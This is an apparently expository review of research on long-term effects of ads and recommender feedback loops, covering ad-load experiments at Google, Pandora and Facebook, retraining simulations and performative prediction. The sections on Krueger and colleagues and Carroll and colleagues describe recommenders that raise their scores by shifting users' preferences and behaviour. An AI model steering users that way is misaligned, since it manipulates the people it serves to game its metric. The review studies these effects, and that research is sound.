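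Google estimated that the cuts would raise revenue in the long run. That estimate is partly a forecast, and Gwern points out that the paper does not report how many users the heavier ad load had driven away or how much less they had searched. The method also leaves out advertisers, who might bid differently once users' habits change. Hohnhold and his co-authors acknowledge that experiments on users are not suited to measuring how advertisers or publishers react.

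Later researchers have made the measurement easier. Sadeghi and colleagues compare how far the treatment and control groups have each moved since the start of an ordinary A/B test. This needs no special group, but a seasonal change in the treatment's effect can look like learning. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that people enter a test on different days. People who have had the new version for a week can serve as the experienced group for those who joined today. In simulations, combining all these comparisons across entry days gave an error range half as wide as that of Google's method.

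Simionato and colleagues at Huawei also show how a measure of clicks per active user can hide people leaving, because anyone who quits drops out of the average. Their alternative multiplies the clicks of an active user by the share of users who are still active, and adds up the result over all future days. They simulated a streaming service that puts an ad between programmes, starting from two weeks of real click data on 41,768 users and adding an invented novelty effect and invented departures. The estimated effect on clicks per active user was clearly positive in the first week (+0.32) and almost zero in the long run (+0.02), either of which would have made the ads look harmless. But the estimated change in the total future clicks expected from each user was negative (−0.70).

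### The Pandora experiment

Pandora, an American internet radio service, directly tested how ads affect listening, and did so for much longer. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, which first appeared in 2018. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora varied the ad schedule in its mobile app for nine groups, each with 1% of listeners. It scheduled three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads in each. Another 10% of listeners kept the usual schedule as a control group. Almost 35 million people took part over the 21 months.

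Pandora did not always have a suitable ad to play, and it left the ads on its website unchanged, so the number of ads people actually heard ranged from 2.7 an hour in the group assigned the fewest to 5.0 in the group assigned the most. By the final month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening time by 2.08%. The relationship was nearly linear, and it made little difference whether the ads came in many short breaks or a few long ones.

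The gap in listening between the heaviest and lightest groups grew for a whole year and mostly stabilised only after 12 to 15 months. A test of a month or two would have shown the right direction but could have underestimated the effect by a factor of three.

Most of the lost listening came from people who used Pandora on fewer days (42%) or did not listen at all in the final month (40%). Only about 18% came from fewer hours on the days when people used Pandora. Whether people open an app at all is partly a matter of habit, which may be why their listening took so long to change.

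More ads also persuaded some people to pay $4.99 a month for the version without them. For every 100,000 listeners, one more ad an hour meant about 145 more subscribers by the end of the experiment and about 340 more people who had stopped listening. Subscriptions and listening may respond at different speeds. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024) describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users. Subscriptions settled in less than six months, while listening took more than a year, as it had in the earlier experiment. A company that ended the experiment at six months would have counted nearly all the new subscribers but not all the lost listening.

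Pandora could not have got these answers from its ordinary records. Goli and colleagues tried, using the 18 million people in the control group, whose ad loads varied naturally. Their estimates of the listening lost per additional ad ranged from 3.5% to 11.5%, and adding more statistical controls made them worse. One likely reason is that Pandora limited how often a listener could hear the same ad. People who listened all day ran out of ads, so heavy listening caused a low ad load, but the low ad load appeared to cause the listening. More ads also appeared to reduce subscriptions in these records, whereas they increased subscriptions in the experiment.

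The Pandora test would still have missed effects that spread from one listener to another, such as someone recommending the service to friends, though Goli and colleagues think these were negligible. Gwern tried to capture such effects on a personal website by turning banner ads on and off for everyone, in random two-day blocks, for most of 2017. The ads reduced total traffic by an estimated 9.7%, and would have reduced it by about 14% if every visitor had seen them. This was one small site with an unusual readership, and two-day blocks are too short to capture habits that take a year to form.

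### Evidence that the long run matters less

Other long experiments found smaller effects or none. LinkedIn used a version of Google's design to vary the spacing of ads in its feed, with about a million members in each group. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana et al., 2019) reports the first three months. Members who saw more ads became less willing to click on them, but this learned change was much smaller than the immediate one, and the extra ads still brought in more revenue. The total number of likes, comments and other interactions in the feed dropped initially, with no further measurable long-term change.

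A short test would have given roughly the right answer here, but Yan and colleagues note that most of the long-term effects were still developing when they reported. The least active members changed most slowly but eventually changed the most. They account for few of the total interactions, so that total can hold steady while some of them gradually stop interacting. The number of different members who interacted with the feed did change over time.

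Sahni and Zhang (2024) found that when a search engine showed some users 17% fewer ads, the users who kept the normal number were more satisfied. Someone searching for a product may want to see who sells it. This fits Google's finding that good ads make people more willing to click, and suggests that ad quality matters as well as the number of ads.

The longest of these experiments was at Facebook. Since 2013, the company has randomly assigned a small share of new accounts to a holdout group that gets almost no ads. In 2022, the group made up 0.5% of all users. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53,083 people with and without ads to find out how much they valued the service. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a random sum, from $5 to $100 in the United States. To encourage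 honest answers, the researchers carried out the choices of a random 2%.

In the 2024 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the median value of a month of Facebook at $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them. The difference was not statistically significant. The survey was large enough to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $3.18, or about 10%. They also found no detectable difference among the people who had been on Facebook longest. Either the ads bothered people little, or useful ads made up for annoying ones. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, similarly argue that social media users are more sensitive to having to pay money than to the number of ads.

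Yet people with ads had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey, a difference far too large to be due to chance. This is close to the Pandora result. If Pandora's straight line continued down to zero ads, which nobody tested, its usual ad load would have reduced listening by about 7%. Ads therefore reduced use on both platforms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may have led people away from Facebook to advertisers' sites, and they regard time spent as a poor measure of how much people benefit. A company that judged the ads by time spent would conclude that they did harm, even though the survey showed no clear loss to users.

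Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and another had worked there during the study. The experiment compared normal ads with almost none, so it can't show what would happen if Facebook doubled them. The survey also covered only people who had used Facebook in the previous month, so it missed anyone who had already left because of the ads.

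## From 2015: Systems that learn from behaviour they caused

The ad experiments at Google and Pandora measured how users' habits changed while each group's ad schedule stayed the same. Most recommenders change too, because companies keep retraining them on how users responded to earlier recommendations. In the mid-2010s, researchers began to study what happens when this cycle repeats many times. They relied mostly on simulations, since few could experiment on a live platform for years.

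### The loop step by step

An accident in the first round of the feedback loop can survive all the later ones.

Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally and plays 20% of the songs from each genre that appear on the home screen. In the first week, the system happens to show 60 jazz songs and 40 folk songs, so the listener plays 12 jazz songs and 8 folk songs. Based on the number of plays, the listener appears to prefer jazz by three to two.

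If the system divides the next 100 places in proportion to plays, it shows 60 jazz songs again and the accident persists. Many rankings favour the leader more strongly, because the highest-scoring items take all the best places. If the places follow the squares of the play counts, jazz gets 69 in the second week, then 84, then 96, then nearly all of them, although the listener's taste never changes. Dividing plays by showings, as inverse propensity weighting does, would have revealed the mistake in the first week, since 12 out of 60 and 8 out of 40 are both 20%. By the fifth week, the system shows hardly any folk songs, so there is little data left for this comparison.

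The loop can also gradually change tastes. If hearing more jazz makes the listener like it more, the next model trains on a preference that the last one helped to create. The log of plays looks much like it does in the first case.

### Concentration, similarity and changed wants

People discussing feedback loops often confuse three effects. One is concentration, which means that a few items take a larger share of everything people consume. Researchers usually measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and approaches 1 when a single item accounts for all consumption.

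Homogenisation means that users become more alike. A common measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two people have both chosen divided by the number that at least one of them has chosen. It is 0 if they chose no items in common and 1 if they chose the same items.

Preference change means that people come to want different things, and would choose differently even if the recommender disappeared.

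Each can occur without the others. If a shop stocks ten books and every customer buys one copy of each, their purchases are identical but no book outsells another. If two listeners each play the same hit 50 times, plus nine songs the other never plays, once each, the hit accounts for 100 of their 118 plays, but it is the only one of their 19 songs that they share. The jazz listener's plays narrowed without any change in taste.

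In the simulations in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024), standard recommenders mainly reduced the differences between users and barely affected how varied each user's own consumption was.

### An early model

*Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems* (Zeng, Yeung and colleagues, 2015) began with real records of the films people had rated, taken from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and from the Netflix Prize data. At each step, every simulated user dropped the oldest film in their record and added a new one. In the main runs, they always chose the new film from a list of 20 similar to those already in their record. One setting controlled whether the list favoured popular or obscure films.

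When the recommender favoured popular films, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.67 to 0.88 on the MovieLens data and from 0.82 to 0.95 on the Netflix data. When it favoured obscure ones, the coefficient fell to 0.31 and 0.28, respectively.

When the researchers changed the setting after the system had settled, they could turn an even distribution into a concentrated one but could only partly reverse the change. The method treats two films as similar if the same people have them, so a film that has lost all its users has no similar films and is never recommended again. A company that notices concentration late may be unable to undo it by adjusting the ranking. The company might also have rejected the more even setting at the start, because favouring obscure films generally made the recommendations less accurate on past data.

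### Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt's simulation

Growing similarity might be harmless if it came from people finding things they like. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, tested this with simulated communities of 100 users, in which ten new items arrived every round. Each item had a fixed value to each user, between 0 and 1, which the researchers called its utility. Users knew 98% of this value in advance, on average, and the recommender had to infer it from their choices. In each round, every user took one item they had not had before, the one with the highest result for:

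known utility × rank^(−0.8)

Rank is the item's position in the recommended list. Position strongly affects choice under this formula, since a user picks the tenth item over the first only if it seems more than 6.3 times as good.

The researchers compared four ordinary recommenders. One ranked items by popularity, one matched items' attributes to the user, one used the choices of the user's social contacts, and one used matrix factorisation, which finds patterns in who chose what. They added a system that ranked at random and an "ideal" one that ranked by true utility. In some runs, they trained each system once, after 50 rounds, and observed it for 50 more. In others, they began training after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

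Some similarity is desirable, because people with the same tastes should choose many of the same items. Chaney and colleagues therefore measured how far similarity exceeded its level under the ideal system. They paired each user with the user the recommender treated as most similar, and calculated the Jaccard index of their two sets of choices. When the recommenders were trained only once, similarity rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, all four ordinary recommenders pushed similarity above that level, and it kept rising over later rounds without a matching gain in utility.

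The losses were uneven, and users who got less utility than they would have from the ideal system generally made choices closer to their nearest neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with minority tastes may suffer most, because the few patterns a system learns describe them poorly. Matrix factorisation and attribute matching homogenised users' choices to a similar degree, but matrix factorisation spread consumption less evenly across items.

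The simulation kept every user's tastes fixed, so it shows a change in behaviour but cannot show whether tastes would change too. Its users also never left or tired of similar items. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data raised utility and reduced homogenisation, so at least part of the harm came from retraining on the data as if earlier recommendations had not influenced it.

### Retraining many recommenders

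Chaney and colleagues invented their users' tastes, but Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used real data in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. They started from the purchase histories of 2,191 American Amazon customers, with purchases sorted into 1,561 product categories. They trained seven recommenders on the first months of data and then simulated two years of shopping, retraining every month. On each simulated day, the customers who had shopped that day in the real data bought the same number of items as they had then, but the simulation determined which items.

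The adoption rate was the probability that a purchase came from the recommender's top 20. Otherwise, the customer chose from a pool of popular items (40%), their own past purchases (40%) and unfamiliar items (20%). The researchers tried six adoption rates, from 0 to 1.

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), largely the same team ran eight recommenders on Amazon data and on listening records from 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The paradox is that recommenders seem to make each person's consumption more varied while making the whole population's less varied. The table shows how the results at the end of the two simulated years change as the adoption rate rises.

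| | Amazon, 2025 | Amazon, 2026 | Last.fm, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety within one person's consumption | Higher | Slightly higher for most recommenders | Much higher |
| Concentration on popular items | Higher for most recommenders | Generally higher | Little change |
| Similarity between users | From 33% lower to 110% higher | More than doubled for three recommenders | At most about 15% higher |

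The widest gap in 2025 was between two neural networks. LightGCN, which caused the 110% rise in similarity, ended up recommending only the 20 most popular categories. NeuMF, which caused the 33% fall, increased purchases across the whole range of categories, although the extra sales in niche categories came mainly from people who already bought them. Accuracy on past data predicted these effects poorly. NeuMF was the most accurate of the seven methods, but ItemKNN, a simple method that was less accurate than LightGCN, also made users slightly less alike.

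The same algorithm's effect also varied between simulations. Two older methods, BPR and SpectralCF, made Amazon customers moderately more alike in the 2025 simulation and more than doubled their similarity in the 2026 one. The team had changed the sample of customers, the tuning of the models and the amount of past data used in each retraining.

Within each run of the 2026 simulation, individual variety fell over time at every adoption rate, even though people who relied more on recommendations had more varied consumption at the end of the two years. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain is an illusion and that the feedback loop steadily narrows what people consume.

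The second conclusion goes further than the simulation supports. In some runs the adoption rate was zero, meaning nobody took a recommendation, so the recommender cannot have caused the decline in those runs. The simulated users' habit of returning to past purchases may account for much of it.

The measure may also contribute. It is the Gini coefficient of a person's purchases across the things they have bought. Someone who has bought three things once each scores 0, the most varied score. Someone who has bought 30 things, 29 of them once and coffee 50 times, scores 0.60 and counts as far less varied. As a purchase record grows, repeated favourites can raise the score even if the person keeps trying new things.

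### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out general conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a stable model. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

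Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, meaning a fixed pattern of how often each kind of case occurs. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the deployed model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution that results from using it. The quantity that matters is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = average error of model θ on data from D(θ)

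An optimal point is the model with the lowest performative risk, where each candidate faces the data that it would itself bring about. A stable point is a model that has the lowest error on the data it brings about, compared with all other models on those same data. Retraining a stable model gives the same model again. Engineers who keep retraining are searching for a stable point, because each round follows this rule:

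next θ = the model with the lowest average error on data from D(current θ)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, γ describes how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the error can change. When a model predicts a single number and the error is the squared difference, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if ε is below 1.

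Suppose a platform predicts how many minutes a day a user will spend on cookery videos, and gives cookery more space when the prediction is higher. Actual viewing then averages 10 + e × prediction. Predicting this average gives the lowest squared error, so each retraining sets the new prediction to 10 plus e times the old one.

| Retraining | Prediction if e = 0.5 | Prediction if e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
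| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 259.6 |
| In the end | 20 | Grows without limit |

A prediction p is stable when p = 10 + e × p, which gives p = 10 ÷ (1 − e). If e is 0.5, the stable prediction is 20, and each retraining halves the remaining distance to it. If e is 1.2, each minute added to the prediction adds 1.2 minutes of viewing, so the prediction stays too low however often the model is retrained. On a real platform, viewing would stop growing when the feed was full or the user ran out of time.

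At the stable point, the average prediction is exactly right, and an offline evaluation would reveal no problem with it. But half of the 20 minutes occur only because the system predicted them and promoted the videos accordingly.

Retraining can also cycle indefinitely. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below a half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model's predictions alternate between 1 and 0.

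### When the stable point is not the best one

In the cookery example, the stable point is also optimal, provided that viewing is equally variable whatever the prediction. Suppose instead that heavier promotion makes viewing more erratic, so that its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is twice the prediction. With e at 0.5, the average squared error is:

(10 − 0.5 × prediction)² + 2 × prediction

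At the stable prediction of 20, the first part is zero and the total is 40. At a prediction of 16, viewing averages 18, so the prediction is two minutes too low. This adds 4 (two squared) to the error, but the variance falls to 32, so the total is 36. The best model therefore predicts slightly too low, because viewing is then less variable and easier to predict. Retraining moves the model away from this point. Fitted to data that average 18 minutes, it predicts 18, which raises average viewing to 19, and over further rounds the prediction returns to 20.

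Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal points lie close together when the data react weakly enough to the model. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove that a stable point can be the worst available, even when retraining reliably leads to it.

Their abstract example can be read as a platform choosing how much to promote a genre, from 0 to 1. The genre's audience grows to 0.75 times the promotion level, and the platform's payoff is promotion × audience − promotion² ÷ 2. Full promotion produces an audience of 0.75 and a payoff of 0.25. Engineers who treat that audience as fixed calculate that cutting promotion to 0.75 would raise the payoff to 0.28. When they do so, the audience shrinks to 0.56 and the payoff falls to 0.14. Repeating the calculation with the new data leads them to cut promotion again. Promotion and payoff both decline towards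 zero, the worst possible result, although each cut looked like an improvement based on the latest data.

Miller and colleagues recommend first estimating how the model changes the data and then choosing a model with that effect in mind. The theory makes the strong assumption that a model produces the same data every time a company deploys it. That leaves out habits that take a year to form, as at Pandora, and films that disappear from the system permanently, as in the model by Zeng and colleagues.

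### Systems that score better by changing their users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by changing who uses the service and what they like, so that their clicks become easier to predict.

The training method determines whether a system exploits the second way. If training rewards only the immediate response to each recommendation, a system gets no credit for later changes in its users. Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer layer of training can remove this protection. They used population-based training, which runs several copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy whose users have become more predictable scores better and is more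 likely to be copied, although nobody made predictable users a goal.

They tested this on a simulated news site with 20 copies. Showing readers a type of article always increased their interest in it, and readers who liked the top article came back more often, so readers changed under ordinary training too. With the outer layer, predictions became accurate sooner, but the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Better predictions alone do not explain this, because among systems with more than 60% accuracy, those with the outer layer had changed their readers more for the same accuracy.

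Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the copies among separate groups of users, so that no copy would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in two simpler tests but failed on the news site. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version has the best long-run metrics selects in a similar way, although the simulation did not include that case.

### Estimating changes in preference before a launch

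In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to predict such changes before a company deploys a new recommender. They train a neural network on logs of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences from their history, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. To simulate a new recommender, they generate its next list, draw a likely choice from it, add that choice to the history and estimate the preferences again. They repeat this many times to forecast how the new recommender would change users' preferences.

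A forecast of how users' preferences will change does not establish whether the change is bad, so Carroll and colleagues compare the predicted preferences with those users started with and those they would have developed if they had seen random items. If the items people choose under a new recommender have little value by either standard, the change deserves investigation.

They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. The table shows the total value of the items chosen by three recommenders. The first maximises the immediate response. The second uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to maximise engagement over time. The third does the same but is also rewarded for choosing items that users would have valued under the two reference standards.

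| Value of chosen items, judged by | Immediate response | Long-term engagement | Long-term engagement, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement by moving people towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Judged by their original preferences, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The adjusted system avoided this but got 30% less engagement than the unadjusted one. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company might disagree.

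Those figures are based on the simulated users' true behaviour. The adjusted system still ranked above the unadjusted one on the network's estimates, but those estimates could be far too favourable. For one long-term system, the network estimated the sum of the three values at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company could therefore trust the method more for comparing two systems than for deciding whether either is safe.

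The researchers also designed this environment so that a system optimising for the long term would gain by changing users' preferences, and they acknowledge that not all real settings have this property. Their reference points are rough, so someone who came to love opera through good recommendations could trigger the same warning as someone a system had manipulated.

### What field data confirm and contradict

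The main objection to this research is that most of it is simulated. Researchers decided how the simulated users would react, and the results partly follow from those decisions. The readers in Krueger and colleagues' simulation always became more interested in what they saw, while the users in Chaney and colleagues' never did. Simulations can show that a feedback loop is able to produce an effect, but not how large the effect is on any real platform.

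Concentration of popularity is the effect best supported by data on real behaviour. In Music Lab, downloads became more unequal when listeners saw songs in order of popularity. Zeng and colleagues found that popularity grew more unequal over time at Netflix, Amazon and MovieLens. The data from these three services have no comparison group, however, so unrelated changes in their catalogues and customers may have contributed to the trend.

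Experiments on live platforms have found opposite effects on variety. In a field experiment that Lee and Hosanagar published in 2018, recommendations based on other customers' behaviour made each person's purchases on an online retail site more varied, but made the site's total sales less varied. Barlacchi and colleagues report that their 2025 results match these findings. An experiment with podcasts on Spotify found the opposite pattern. Barlacchi and colleagues cite it as evidence that recommendations narrow individual listening. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), a retitled version of the review by Pappalardo and colleagues, personalised recommendations made podcast streaming more diverse across the platform as a whole.

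The survey also describes a retail experiment in which showing customers the products they had recently viewed reduced the diversity of total sales but had no effect on individual diversity. Such a list does not need a model that learns from other customers, so some of the concentration that people blame on retraining may come from displaying certain products prominently.

Field experiments confirm that individual and collective variety can move in opposite directions, but the direction differs between platforms. These experiments also tend to be short. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a large five-week experiment at Netflix, which showed some categories of titles more often to groups of about a million users each. By comparison, Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two years of monthly retraining. One field experiment did follow the feedback loop beyond the original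 change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that a live system learned from behaviour that a temporary campaign had caused.

Preference change has the weakest field evidence of the three effects. A lasting change in people's logged choices could come from new tastes or from a system that keeps offering the same things. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice.

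## From 2017: Changes that first reduced usage and later raised it

In three long experiments with real users, one at YouTube and two at Facebook, making the service less sensational or less intrusive reduced usage in the first weeks and increased it later. All three changes would have looked like mistakes in a two-week test.

### YouTube's tabloid-style videos

In 2015, YouTube noticed that sensational tabloid content was appearing on users' homepages, according to its 2021 post about its recommendation system. Its engineers lowered the ranking scores of videos that the software classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Cristos Goodrow, who had also overseen the move to watch time, said in a book by the investor John Doerr, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and risen above the level in a holdout group.

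An early loss is unsurprising. The model had ranked these videos highly because it predicted that people would watch them, so demoting them replaced them with videos that had lower predicted watch time.

YouTube's own post does not mention the early loss. It reports that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with having no limits on such videos. If the 0.5% is an average, and watch time was 0.5% low for the first three of the eleven weeks, it must have been about 0.9% high for the other eight. If the 0.5% is the level at the end, and watch time climbed steadily from its low point, the later gains had not yet made up for the early loss. Neither account gives weekly figures or a margin of error.

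### Facebook's holdout without quality terms

Facebook's ranking score includes quality terms, which raise or lower a post regardless of who is viewing it. Some demote clickbait and links to ad farms (websites that exist mainly to display ads). Facebook removed many of the quality terms for a randomly chosen group of users, which it called the minimal integrity holdout.

After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. Removing the clickbait and ad-farm terms had the largest effect. After two years, the same group was less active than other users. So the quality terms reduced activity on Facebook at first and raised it later. The one-month figure comes from leaked internal documents and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite both, do not report how much less active the group was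 after two years.

In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, explained why companies struggle to act on such results. He said it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse numbers now for a benefit in two years, when nobody knows what will turn out to be good by then. The benefit may also arrive too late to count towards a team's holdout goals.

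Companies disagree about whether low-quality content is more engaging. YouTube reports no evidence that videos close to breaking its rules are more engaging on average, and notes that flat-earth videos get relatively few views. A 2019 internal analysis at Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be low quality.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that when a feed ranks by both engagement and quality, the posts people see are an unreliable guide to this question. Suppose half of all posts are engaging, half are good, and the two properties are unrelated. If the feed leaves out only the posts that are neither, all the poor posts that users see are engaging, but only half of the good ones are. An analyst looking at the posts users see would conclude that poor quality makes posts engaging.

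### Fewer notifications

Facebook also tested sending some users only a few notifications, chosen for relevance, such as those it predicted users would rate five out of five in a survey. According to a post by Meta's data scientists, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), visits to Facebook fell at first. The team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the service more, and kept the experiment running for a year. Usage slowly recovered and ended higher than it would have been with the usual number of notifications. The quoted passages do not give the size of the loss or the gain.

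The data scientists attribute the recovery to more visits that no notification had prompted. The invented figures below show how this could work.

| Visits | Before | First weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted by a notification | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Unprompted | 70 | 70 | 93 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 103 |

A two-week test would have recorded a 20% loss. The team would also have reached the wrong conclusion if it had judged the change only by prompted visits, which never recovered.

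### Why usage might recover

One explanation is that people used to opening Facebook when their phone buzzes need time to start opening it without a prompt. Such changes can be slow. In the Pandora experiment, the gap in listening between groups took more than a year to settle.

Another explanation is trust, which concerns how people respond to what the service offers once they are there. A viewer who has watched several disappointing videos may stop trying the suggestions and need many good ones before trying them again. Google found something similar with ads. The longer people had been shown fewer ads, the more they clicked on the remaining ones.

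Dissatisfied users may also take a while to leave. Suppose that removing quality terms immediately raises the activity of each remaining user by 0.45%, but makes an extra 0.05% of the original users quit every month. Total activity is up by 0.4% after one month, as it was at Facebook (the other figures here are hypothetical). The gain disappears after nine months, and after two years activity is down by about 0.8%. A metric of activity per remaining user would show a gain of 0.45% throughout. A departure rate too small to notice in a short test could therefore reverse the result.

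The fourth explanation, which does not require users to change, is that YouTube's model improved. The model had been trained on logs in which tabloid videos often had the best positions, so its predictions may have been less accurate for the videos that replaced them. As engineers retrained it on responses to the new recommendations, it could have become better at choosing among those videos.

An experiment could separate these explanations with a fresh comparison group, as Google did in its ad studies. On day 90 of a change like YouTube's, engineers would give the new ranking for one day to people who had always had the old one. If these people watched less while those who had used the new ranking for 90 days watched more, their experience with it must have caused the difference. If both groups watched more, the cause would be something they share, such as a better model or a better supply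 of videos.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Habit | Experienced users open the app unprompted on more days, but respond to the same item just as fresh users do |
| Trust | Experienced users respond better than fresh users to the same item |
| Late departures | Activity per remaining user barely changes, while the gap in the number of remaining users keeps growing |
| Model adaptation | Fresh users watch more on their first day, and usage does not recover in a group whose model engineers have frozen |

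The fresh group would not settle every case, because a recommender also learns about each person. Fresh users may watch less partly because the model has no record of how they respond to the new selection. Engineers could check this by hiding the last 90 days of experienced users' history from the model to see whether the gain disappears.

None of the three published accounts includes such a comparison. Meta's data scientists cite unprompted visits, which fit the habit explanation, but total unprompted visits would also rise if fewer people had quit. Facebook's holdout result fits both the trust and late-departure explanations, because clickbait disappoints people after they click. It also fits an increase in clickbait over the two years, which would have made the missing quality terms more valuable even if users had not changed. YouTube's result is consistent with all four explanations.

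Asking users directly about trust has not worked well. As with satisfaction, even large changes generally had no detectable effect on whether people thought Facebook "cares about you".

### Losses without a recovery

In November 2020, The New York Times reported on a set of Facebook experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that users were more likely to call widely seen posts bad. Its engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts.

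The first version made objectionable posts less visible but also reduced sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook. The team then demoted more posts, but less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved it. The company had rejected the stronger version on early results instead of waiting to see whether sessions would recover, so the case does not show whether they would have.

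Other drops in usage have lasted. Users whom platforms kept on chronological feeds continued to use the platforms much less for months or years. Kohavi and his colleagues had also found no such reversals at Microsoft, though their tests were much shorter.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested feed changes that no platform had chosen. They recruited 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X, who installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts. For six months from September 2024, the extension either left a user's feed alone or applied one of five rankings, each intended to improve relations between political groups or inform users. Across the five rankings, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

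Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users take about three months to adjust to a change, and suspect that they measured the effect after users had adjusted. If so, the losses on Facebook and Reddit were not temporary. However, the study covered only desktop use, and the platforms did not build the new rankings into their models, as a company launching them would have. Participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences overall, so the increase in time on X does not show that its users were happier.

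### Which results become public

Published recoveries are weak evidence of how often usage recovers. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that reduce usage in the first two weeks. It ends 90 of the tests and extends the ten that its staff have a particular reason to believe in. Usage recovers in four of the ten, and the company publishes only those four. Outsiders see four recoveries and no failures, although usage recovered in only 40% of the extended tests. The rate for the other 90 changes would probably have been even lower, because staff chose the most promising ones to extend.

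The two accounts that companies released themselves both suit the companies' interests. YouTube used its result to argue that demoting low-quality videos is good for business, and Meta's data scientists wrote theirs to share a success with other teams. The Facebook holdout became public through a leak and a journalist's reporting, so the company is less likely to have selected it for its message, though leakers and journalists also choose striking cases.

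The public record can exaggerate how often extended tests succeed, but it can also miss gains because some changes that would eventually have raised usage never get a long test. In BNN Bloomberg's *Facebook hobbled team tasked with stemming harmful content*, Frances Haugen, who leaked the Facebook documents, said a data scientist might be discouraged from working on a long-term improvement that could not show an impact within three to six months, and the idea would be dropped.

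Stray and colleagues avoided much of this problem by registering their outcomes and analysis in advance, which made it difficult to later leave out platforms with unfavourable results. But this is one study of three platforms, two of which lost usage.

### Deciding without a year's wait

Large platforms still use long holdouts, but these produce results too late to inform most launches. While a holdout runs, the people in it may get a version that the company considers worse. Smaller platforms usually have too few users for such tests. Jonathan Stray told Hendrix that smaller platforms cannot easily learn from larger ones either, because companies treat their results as trade secrets.

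Item surveys offer a quicker signal because people give their opinion of a particular post or video directly, instead of having it inferred from a click. Zhang and Chen's *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (2016) reported that Facebook asked tens of thousands of people a day to rate, from one to five stars, how much they wanted to see particular stories. Meta later found that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less content of that kind.

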